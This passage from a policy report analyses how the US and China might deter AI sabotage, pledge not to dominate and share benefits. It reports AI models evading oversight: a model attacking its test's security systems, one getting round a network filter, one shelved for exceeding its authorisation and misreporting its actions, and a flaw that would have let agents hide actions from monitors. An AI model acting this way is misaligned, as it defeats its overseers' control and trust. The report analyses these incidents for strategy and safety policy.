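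David Abecassis, another critic, warned that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years. Even if they are right, the rival would have only that long to detect the change, confirm it and agree on a response.

The best point made by MAIM's defenders is that critics blame it for dangers that would exist in any race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments whether or not anyone had a doctrine of sabotage. But an open doctrine would give governments more to misread. If saboteurs can disguise their work as ordinary failures, governments will suspect sabotage when systems fail on their own. An AI agent that escaped by accident into a Chinese laboratory's network would also look much more like a deliberate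 attack if Washington had announced that it was ready to carry one out.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard this sabotage as self-defence and argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. Mueller notes that striking first against an imminent attack may be legal, but striking to stop a rival from growing stronger usually is not. Since a state can always claim that an attack was imminent, its promise to sabotage only in self-defence would give a rival little protection.

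The two sides disagree most deeply about whether states would accept inspection without a threat behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not rush to build verification systems unless sabotage gives them a strong reason. The Stockholm agreement is a partial counterexample, because the Soviet Union accepted inspectors without any threat to sabotage its army. But it gained inspection rights in return, and a country that expects to win an AI race may value such a bargain less. MAIM describes a real temptation to sabotage rivals, but the case that openly organising such sabotage would make states safer is much weaker.

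### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three kinds: making it likely to fail (denial), making its consequences too severe for the attacker (punishment), and making peace more attractive (reassurance). In the example, denial lowers the rival's present chance of success, punishment worsens the consequences of attacking, and reassurance improves what the rival expects from waiting.

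Denial includes missile defences, concealment, stronger buildings, tighter computer security and spare capacity, some of which could be in allied countries. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading computing power over protected data centres if AGI depends on very large amounts of it, so that no single site is indispensable. A government can start on this without its rival's agreement, and the protection works against any attacker. But the government has to pay in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

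Mueller points out that denial also works badly against cheap attacks. Suppose a hack costs the weaker state only 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of stopping the shift in power. Success would raise what the weaker state can expect from the future from 5 to 35, so the attempt brings an average gain of 3, which is more than it costs. Such attempts will continue even if nine out of ten fail, unless the victim can also make them costly.

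That requires punishment. A threat to respond in kind may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its rival's better one. The retaliation would have to hurt the attacker in some other way. In the example, the total cost of attacking would have to rise from 15 to 40.

Nuclear weapons and large armies probably discourage open attacks on American or Chinese data centres, but few rivals would believe a threat of war over a corrupted training run. A covert attacker may also expect to avoid punishment. Mueller therefore considers the ability to trace attacks clearly worth having, and it would also help clear an innocent government after an accident.

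Some of the remedies conflict. A state could make retaliation more believable by putting data centres near civilians, so that any strike would carry a greater risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend remote sites, to keep cities out of the conflict. Remote sites are safer if deterrence fails, and a government that built near civilians would have trouble explaining the decision to them.

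Mueller uses the example of Japan in 1941 to argue that reassurance belongs in the same strategy, because leaders who think peace will ruin them may start a war they are likely to lose. He suggests technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, transparency about American aims, and possibly deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure exposed to attack. Leaving it exposed would be difficult in the United States, where private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it has backups. It would reassure Beijing only if an attack could do enough damage to matter.

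### Mazarr's pledge and the Rideout strategy

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would make this part of its official doctrine. He acknowledges that the two governments trust each other too little for a promise to be enough, so he would combine it with better intelligence about rival programmes and continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, he would add resilience, which means preparing AI infrastructure and society in general to withstand attacks and keep working.

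Mazarr argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War. The nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which left neither able to gain by striking first. He wants the same to be true of AI, so that a government considering an attack could neither stop its rival's programme nor escape retaliation.

The pledge has its own commitment problem, because a state that expects a payoff of 40 from attacking and 15 from waiting has an incentive to break it. Resilience makes the pledge easier to believe, because once an attack's chance of success is below about 0.27, the state does better by keeping its promise. The pledge matters less at that point, but it could still discourage generals from planning for sabotage and give cautious officials something to cite in a crisis.

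It would also need to say how it applied to spying. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes, and intelligence services will get some of that knowledge by hacking. Software planted to watch a training run might also be able to ruin it, and engineers who found the software could not be sure what it was for. The two governments are unlikely to give up spying, but they could promise never to alter or disable the systems used to train and run AI models. Breaking that promise would at least leave evidence in the damaged system, though investigators would still have to rule out an ordinary fault and find out who was responsible.

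*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also starts from resilience. The name recalls nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike and still respond. The strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter new weapons that an adversary built with AI. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for the years after advanced AI arrives. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

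A state that protects its own AI industry lowers its rival's chance of a successful attack. If it also prepares for its rival's new weapons, it keeps up its own chances in a later conflict and has less reason to attack first. If both countries took both measures, neither measure would have to work perfectly. In the example, if the weaker state's present chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.4, attacking would be worth 29. Waiting would then be just as good if its later chance were 0.34, rather than the 0.45 it would otherwise need.

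If only the leader became resilient, its rival could be worse off, because the leader would be safe from attack but could still strike to preserve its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider that kind of strike relatively more likely. American planners who adopt Rideout should therefore want China to protect its AI industry too, at least against sabotage. That would be hard to defend in Washington, where many officials would prefer to keep Chinese data centres vulnerable.

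### When protection looks like preparation for a breakout

If a government moves its largest training site underground, it may want to protect the site from a rival that has talked about sabotage. The rival may instead see the move as preparation for a breakout, a rapid bid for a decisive lead that nobody can interrupt. Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

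How alarming the tunnel is depends on how often states dig one without planning a breakout. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a breakout at 50% and thinks 90% of states planning one would bury their main site. If 80% of states with no such plan would also bury theirs, because they had all accepted RAND's advice on resilience, the discovery would raise the rival's estimate only to 53%. If the two countries had agreed not to fortify their sites, perhaps only 10% of states with no such plan would dig, and the same discovery would raise the estimate to 90%.

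Two governments could adopt either rule, but they need to adopt the same one. The right choice depends on how quickly AI can change the balance of power. If a sudden breakout is possible, exposed sites leave the country that is behind able to attack as a last resort, and hardening them would remove that option. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, that option is less necessary and the danger of a mistaken attack is greater. The case for protecting sites is therefore stronger while neither side is close to a breakout, and governments should probably agree to protect them before either thinks the other is close.

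If an attack would succeed half the time this year but almost never once a protective tunnel is finished, the construction also gives the rival a reason to attack before then. Two countries could reduce this pressure by protecting their sites in small steps on a shared schedule, starting with backup capacity, which an outsider is less likely to see as fortification.

Better computer security can create a similar problem. A state that is behind may be counting on theft to catch up, so its prospects look worse if a rival's laboratory becomes impossible to rob. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. Dangerous models still need protection, since terrorists could steal them too, but the leading state should probably also give its rival some other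 way to avoid being left far behind, such as the technology exchanges Mueller suggests.

| Protective measure | How it discourages attack | Why a rival may be alarmed | How to make it less alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup capacity at several sites | No single strike stops the programme | Extra computing power could serve a secret training run | Declare the total and let auditors check how much is in use |
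| Burying or armouring the main training sites | A strike is likely to fail | A state planning a breakout would want the same | Build on a schedule that both countries follow |
| Tighter security for models | Spies and saboteurs cannot get in | The rival loses a way to catch up | Offer some technology openly |
| Better tracing of attacks | A saboteur cannot expect to stay hidden | Little reason for alarm, unless it involves breaking into the rival's networks | Agree on what evidence each side will share |

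Transparency has the opposite drawback. Mueller warns that it can increase a rival's ability to attack even while it reduces suspicion. In the example, a state with a 0.27 chance of success has no reason to attack. If a detailed disclosure raised that chance to 0.35, attacking would be worth 23.5, while waiting would still be worth only 15.

Some disclosures help an attacker more than others. The largest data centres are already visible to satellites, so a state gives away little by admitting that they exist. Revealing which of them a current training run depends on would be much riskier. Hendrycks and colleagues list the weak points a saboteur would look for, including cooling and power systems, the software that handles faulty chips, and the phones and messaging accounts of staff. Negotiators could use this list to decide what inspectors should not see.

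Governments could promptly exchange internal test scores and the total computing used for research, but withhold the location of each training run until it had finished. The scores and totals would show a rival how fast it is falling behind without helping it aim a missile or break into a cooling system.

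## Pledging how superior AI would be used

A state that falls far behind in AI, and neither attacks the leader nor catches up, has to accept whatever the leader does next. The leader could try to reassure it with two kinds of pledge. In a non-domination pledge, a state promises not to use superior AI to impose its will on others. In a benefit-sharing pledge, it promises them part of what the AI produces. Careful drafting cannot remove the commitment problem from either pledge, but it can make a breach obvious.

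### What the text would have to specify

A general promise not to seek dominance leaves open what the leader may do, who decides whether it has broken its word, and what happens then. A more useful draft might look like this:

| | Pledge not to dominate | Pledge to share benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Acts forbidden, or benefits owed | No use of AI to disable the other side's nuclear forces or the systems that command them, to overthrow or covertly manipulate its government, or to seize territory | A fixed amount of computing time on the leader's best models, a fixed share of AI revenue, or both |
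| Trigger | None: the pledge applies from the day of signature | A measured gap, such as 12 months between the two sides' best models on agreed tests |
| Judge | A panel with members from each side and from third countries, and no veto | The same panel, using measurements by evaluators whom both sides accept |
| Remedy | The injured side may suspend its own duties, and the offender forfeits assets it has deposited in third countries | The panel pays what is owed from a fund that the leader filled in advance |

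The list of forbidden acts would be the hardest part to negotiate. China would probably want it to cover chip export controls, which the United States treats as ordinary security policy. Missile shields are also a difficulty because they could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless without attacking anyone, so a list limited to attacks would miss one of the main routes to dominance.

A state could easily evade a non-domination pledge that took effect only once it had "superior AI" by denying that it had any. Benefit-sharing does need a trigger, because there may be little to share at first, but the leading state should not be the one to measure whether the trigger has been met. Publishing the pledge's text would at least let outsiders argue about what would break it, which they cannot do with the November 2026 understanding on military decisions because it has no published text.

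### Nuclear pledges

In April 1995 the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none. China's promise was unconditional. The other four made an exception for a state that joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies. The victim of a nuclear attack could appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. Many non-nuclear states wanted a binding treaty instead and still ask for one. The promises were fairly easy to believe, mainly because the nuclear powers had little wish to use nuclear weapons in this way. They are a poor guide to pledges about AI, because the acts those pledges would forbid could be tempting.

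Ukraine received a broader promise as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The only remedies were consultation and, if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia could block any action. The wording was clear enough for everyone to see that Russia broke the promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, but that clarity did not stop either attack.

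The NPT also contains a benefit-sharing pledge. Under Article IV, members keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States believed part of this pledge because they received some of the promised help. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has trained staff and helped members use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming.

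But Article IV doesn't say how much technology states must share or who decides whether they have shared enough, and the countries that sell nuclear technology decide among themselves what to export. They have been reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium, because the same plants can make material for bombs. Iran insisted that the article gave it a right to enrich, and the United States disagreed. In 2008 the suppliers also opened trade with India, which had never joined the treaty. This showed members that a country could get the benefits without accepting the limits.

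The dispute over enrichment would probably recur with AI. A country that buys reactor fuel instead of enriching its own uranium depends on the seller. Similarly, a country could have generous access to a rival's models and still be unable to build its own.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders feared that, with a working missile defence, the United States might strike first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. This was much like the fear that AI could give one state a decisive advantage. Reagan promised to share the missile defence with the Soviet Union.

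Reagan made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he was ready to agree at once to a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence as the two sides eliminated ballistic missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he spoke the next morning of a binding treaty to share research. He said this was in America's own interest, since the technology would not be a threat if everyone had it.

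Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

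American records suggest that Gorbachev was right to doubt the offer, whatever Reagan intended. In mid-1986 the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council* still listed finding a way to share the benefits as one of the government's tasks. The Defense Secretary, Weinberger (1986), noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that the United States would make the defence available once it knew the system worked. Washington would therefore have decided when that condition was met.

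Officials did not agree on what they were offering, either. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from early 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz reminded colleagues that they were offering "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He meant that the whole world would benefit from having no ballistic missiles. Reagan now suggested an international defence, with an international group to monitor the work. He said "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether Washington would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead.

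Gorbachev wanted an immediate restriction. Both countries would promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years, and would keep SDI research inside laboratories. The final American text, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), also had a ten-year pledge, but it allowed any development and testing the treaty permitted. Reagan and Gorbachev parted without a deal. In remarks printed by the Los Angeles Times (1986), Gorbachev accused the administration of seeking military superiority through SDI.

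Gorbachev's refusal may have been partly a bargaining position, since he also told Reagan that SDI did not worry him militarily and that the Soviet Union would respond in its own way. But his remark about milk factories is a good test of any sharing pledge. He judged a very large promise about the future by much smaller transfers that the United States could have made that week and had refused. A Chinese official who heard an American promise to share superintelligence could raise the same objection about chips.

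### What existing AI proposals would share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides sharing into three kinds. Each gives a rival something different, and the leader can withdraw some more easily than others.

| What the leader shares | Possible forms | What the rival gains | What the leader could take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Applications, paid connections to a model, open models | Use of AI in its economy and public services | Everything except open models that the rival has already copied |
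| Revenue | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a global development fund | Money, but little influence over the technology | All future payments, and perhaps assets held in the leader's country |
| The ability to build | Computing power, data, trained people, training methods | A degree of independence | Future chips and rented computing, but not knowledge |

The best-known proposal for sharing AI revenue is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. That would be over a trillion dollars a year, which no company has earned. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites the clause as an example of deliberate sharing, as opposed to benefits that spread through markets.

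As a contract, the clause does well on three of the four points in the draft. Accountants can measure the trigger, and a court can judge disputes and order the company to pay. But the clause binds a company, not a government, and a government could change the law or take control of the company. The money might also go to good causes that do nothing for the rival. And profits on that scale would probably arrive after the shift in power that the rival feared.

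Dennis and colleagues only briefly consider sharing benefits between rivals. They write that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be politically harder than sharing with poorer countries, the focus of most of their proposals.

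Governments' own programmes also concentrate on third countries. Dennis and colleagues report that China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 included "shared benefits" as one of three basic principles, along with support for AI infrastructure in poorer states. In July 2025 China added a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for wider access to computing, data and open models. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The plan sets out aims but does not specify how much China owes to anyone or what would count as failing to deliver.

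The American programmes are more openly competitive. The Biden administration pledged $100 million through a partnership on inclusive AI. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump officials have valued other countries' access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. One of its stated aims was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

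These programmes might win support in Africa or South-East Asia, but they do little to reassure Beijing and Washington about each other. An American export package that displaces Chinese suppliers benefits the buyer at China's expense. Each government could make its programme more reassuring by opening part of it to the other, perhaps starting with medical or climate models.

### Making a pledge harder to break

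A pledge to share benefits is worth more to a rival if the leader delivers some of them in advance. Suppose the promised benefits are worth 30 to the rival, which sees only a 40% chance that the leader will deliver them once it is dominant. A promise to deliver everything later is then worth 12. If the leader delivers a third now, the package is worth 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18. Ukraine's experience supports this. Under a separate agreement of January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian reactors in return for the warheads Ukraine shipped out, and Ukraine kept the benefit of that fuel even though the promise about its borders failed.

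Sharing benefits early does not bind the leader to keep sharing them. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that plans around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them. A hospital system that runs on a foreign model is an example. The rival should therefore prefer early benefits that last without further help, such as trained engineers or a model it can keep.

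**Dependence on the other side's supplies.** A state that leads in AI has more reason to keep a pledge if breaking it would mean losing supplies it needs. China dominates the processing of rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers require. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and they suggest that states could deliberately preserve this dependence. But superior AI may help the leader find substitutes, so the dependence is likely to be strongest while the pledge is easy to keep and may weaken just when the rival needs it. Either side can also use the other's dependence for blackmail.

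**Joint ownership.** If several states own the most advanced AI together, none of them has to trust another to hand over the benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation whose rules would distribute benefits fairly among its members, but acknowledges that security might require the consortium to be selective about who works there. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a looser version, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which could develop or acquire AI systems and give states legitimate access to them.

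But the building has to be in some country, and that country's police could seize it before the other owners could act. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, so Beijing has a recent example of a state losing access to property held abroad. Joint ownership would protect the weaker side better if the owners divided the computers, the model weights and the staff between countries, so that no host could run the system alone.

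States can also make sharing depend on the recipient's conduct. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* describes a scheme in which states certified as following safety rules would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. That gives outsiders a reason to join, but it does not restrain the leading AI state, which needs the trade least.

### Building the pledge into chips

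Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to make computers enforce part of a pledge. Each AI chip would carry a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove what the chip had been doing, and in some versions it could block forbidden work.

Aarne and Petrie list seven ways in which states could keep AI from upsetting the balance of power. FlexHEGs would help with most of them:

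1. **Cap the inputs to a model**, such as its size, its training data or the computing used to train it. Chips can check this fairly easily. Better algorithms would still produce stronger models from the same inputs, and a state with more total computing could use the rest to find those algorithms faster.
2. **Cap the total computing in data centres.** This would weaken that feedback loop and needs only good tracking of chips, not special hardware.
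3. **Cap what models can do**, using capability tests. This deals with the danger more directly, but the tests would have to withstand developers who were trying to hide a model's abilities. A state with more computing could also still run more copies of a permitted model.
4. **Share access to the leading models.** The chips could let another state use a model privately, prevent it from extracting the weights or removing safeguards, and prevent the leader from withdrawing access. Forcing the leader to share in the first place is harder, and may need a trusted third party.
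5. **Give each side a veto.** In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew a digital licence. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run. The side behind could use the threat to bargain for a slower pace or for shared technology.
6. **Move all frontier development into one international project**, and use the chips to show that nobody is running another.
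7. **Limit the size of armed forces to about their present level.** Outsiders could check this without flexHEGs, but it would not help if AI brought military advantages that required no new equipment, such as better hacking or strategy.

The fourth option comes closest to the benefit-sharing pledge in the draft. It would have answered part of Gorbachev's objection, because once the other state had the model on its own chips, the leader could not take it back. The fifth changes the relationship more, since the weaker side would no longer depend on the leader's goodwill. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a form of mutual assured AI malfunction that involves no explosions.

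They also consider "sovereignty guarantees", which resemble the non-domination pledge. A state would keep its lead in AI but promise not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Traditional treaties can restrict a known technology such as missile defence, but verifying a promise about weapons nobody has thought of yet might require monitoring a country's entire research system.

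All of this depends on trust in the guarantee processor. A state that designed it alone could hide a back door. Rivals could design it together and justify each choice, or install two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think duplication might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they consider bearable.

Factories would need inspectors too. If inspectors took apart one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. But a thief may need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a secret training programme than at protecting a shared model from theft.

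The strictest version, in which common rules are built into all chips and states can change them only by agreement, could also fail the most suddenly. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could block a repair and be the only power free to race. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on automatic enforcement, because although each side could break it more easily, the other could respond at once.

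Their simple model suggests that states might have reason to stay in. A 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to deter a state that values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and would have a 75% chance of winning if it broke out first. But if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking out is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for staying in, so leaders would have to regard catastrophe as worse than defeat to be deterred.

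The political obstacle is timing. The leading state would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which lets it keep its lead. The state behind should prefer a guarantee of the balance of power and demand it early, while it still has military and economic leverage. If it accepts the weaker guarantee and waits, it may have little left to bargain with when an unforeseen weapon appears. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative, and they doubt that governments would adopt anything like flexHEGs unless they came to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology.

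### Whether sharing strengthens the rival

Critics of benefit-sharing can argue that it would help the state the leader fears. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap, which gives a lagging state a reason to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100, entering it costs 20, and the lagging state has a 10% chance of winning. Entering is then worth −10, so the state stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30%, entering is worth 10 and the state joins the race. But if the leader also pays it a share of revenue worth 15 only while it stays out, staying out is again the better choice. Without that condition, the payment would not change the state's decision, because it could take the money and race anyway.

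The danger therefore depends on what the leader shares and on what terms. Sharing the ability to build AI reassures other states most, because the leader cannot easily take it back, but for the same reason it strengthens a hostile rival most. Sharing revenue is safer, though a government can spend it on chips. The risk of sharing access to models falls between the two. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that developers may restrict access to their models to prevent imitation. A rival could also use a strong model to speed up its own AI research.

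Sharing some benefits also helps the giver. According to Dennis and colleagues, the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. Sharing AI that detects disease outbreaks or repairs faulty software could also help both sides, although a tool that finds software flaws can also help an attacker.

A leading state that wanted a rival to believe its larger promises could start by delivering benefits of this kind on a published schedule. It could then share revenue for as long as the rival kept to agreed limits. It would have to share the ability to build superior AI last, or not at all. A rival that expected never to receive that ability would have reason to continue its own AI programme, and the leading state could not fairly treat this as proof of hostile intent.

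## When one reassurance undermines another

Most evidence that a state's developers are competent also reveals something about the state's power, which may alarm a rival more than the competence reassures it. A government that offers several reassurances at once therefore has to check how each affects the others.

### Security that looks like secrecy

A developer that cannot stop thieves from copying its models endangers everyone, including its government's rivals. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security for Astra, the company's most capable model: isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted model weights. A foreign government should worry less about accidents and theft after reading this.

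It may worry more about a race, because a secret programme would take the same steps. Better security would also stop many of the leaks that Katzke and Futerman expect to expose a hidden superintelligence project. (Hardened data centres raise a similar suspicion.)

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that Washington and Beijing could agree on a minimum level of security for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects. Each country would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded, and he thinks the same could be true of AI. Securing frontier models may be so difficult that the two countries must either both remain insecure or work together, with researchers testing secure chip designs in the open scientific literature.

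If each state knows how the other secures its model weights, the security is less suspicious, but neither learns what models the other has. An agreement should therefore also let auditors count the models that score above an agreed threshold on a test and check the total computing used for research. Auditors could do both without removing any weights from the building.

### Control that makes a model more usable

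An AI system that might ignore its orders is a poor weapon. Suppose a successful AI cyberattack is worth 100 to a state, and one that spreads beyond its target is worth −200. If the chance of spreading is 40%, the attack's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so a sensible commander would not launch it. If better control cuts that chance to 5%, the expected value rises to 85, and the commander has a reason to attack.

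OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example of both effects. The company gave its models the hardest problems from a hacking test and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the problems legitimately. A government afraid of another runaway agent should find this encouraging, but its defence ministry might worry that the Americans have a very strong hacking model that stays on its assigned target.

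Keeping control methods secret from a rival would be a bad solution, because the rival's accidents could cross borders too. A state can instead limit who may use the controlled model. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, and a government could publish similar limits for its armed forces. A government that shares control methods abroad could start with those that stop a model or alert its operators, because these help an attacker less than methods that make the model follow complicated instructions.

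### Safety methods that speed up a rival

Some safety methods also make models more capable. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was improving the systems that score a model's answers during training and discouraging models from exploiting flaws in the scoring. A model that cannot exploit these flaws probably learns more from its training. A state that gave these methods to a rival would have less reason to fear the rival's accidents, but it would also have to worry more about the rival's progress.

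*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal study of when states deploy risky technology, suggests that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up. Sharing a safety method that helped it catch up could therefore hasten the deployment that the method was meant to make safer.

Monitoring is a better thing to share. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors use about 20% as much computing as the model activity they watch. A rival that copied them would make its laboratory safer and, if anything, slower, though it might decide against copying them because of the slowdown.

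The leader could also ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In the model, such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. The leader might offer medical AI models in exchange for restraint on hacking models, but both sides would still need a way to verify that restraint.

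### What a safety notice reveals

*Path to Astra* is mostly about safeguards, but OpenAI had to explain why the model needed them. The company disclosed that Astra scored perfectly on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. In a newer test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. It also built an attack that escaped from a web browser and ran commands on the computer.

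A reader who feared an accident would learn that OpenAI had measured the danger before release, while one who feared domination would learn that an American company had a powerful offensive tool. Incident reports create the same conflict.

Developers can reduce the harm by giving different readers different details. The people who maintain the faulty software need to know exactly how to fix it, and OpenAI was reporting the two flaws to them. A rival government needs to know how serious the danger is, which safeguards apply and whether any of its own systems are at risk, but it does not need a working attack. Brundage also suggests developers give other countries advance notice of major releases and large gains in capability, so officials do not first learn of them from the news.

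### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

A slower pace gives developers more time to test, but a rival may not believe that the pace is really slower. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why:

- **7 August:** OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, which covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.
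- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted that run under the new rules. Four days later it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards.
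- **20 September:** A research model got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).
- **28 September:** OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, as The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* (2026) reports.
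- **23 October:** OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on 1 October.

A White House official told Axios only that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the August delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The three readings below are this report's analysis, and no government is known to have adopted any of them.

OpenAI gave up something valuable by being cautious. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and dropped a product shortly before its annual developer conference. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts thought the computing for its investigation of the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The company had also become faster at noticing trouble. In July it took eight days to get an alert about the attack on Hugging Face. In September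 its monitors flagged the forbidden queries within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing them three minutes later. But stopping the run took about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed.

A less charitable official could conclude that OpenAI stopped because it could not control its models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which nobody has named. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified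 this. An official who drew this conclusion would worry less about American dominance and more about an American accident. He might also see a chance to catch up, since the two training pauses totaled 25 days.

**Hidden capability.** OpenAI's first pause followed a discovery about what Astra could do, so rivals could learn from the pause that OpenAI had a stronger model. The cancelled release is even more ambiguous. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but has "an extremely high bar" for those it releases to users. A rival could infer that GPT-6.1 Astra might still be good enough to work on its successor in private. The late announcement in October would add to this suspicion, because anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought for three weeks that training was still paused.

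These readings are hard to tell apart because a pause in one activity may not slow the whole company. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customers' products continued in August. Most of the computing power that OpenAI withdrew from Astra-class models went to other models.

OpenAI's notices gave reasons and described some of the work that continued. A developer trying to reassure a rival would also disclose the total computing used for research before and during the pause, state whether it was still using a shelved model internally, and announce the end of the pause on the day it ends. An outside evaluator could check all three points without learning how the model works.

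Even a well-documented pause by one company does not bind anyone else. Axios reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. A Chinese official would have reason to ask whether the next American company to face this problem would pause.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

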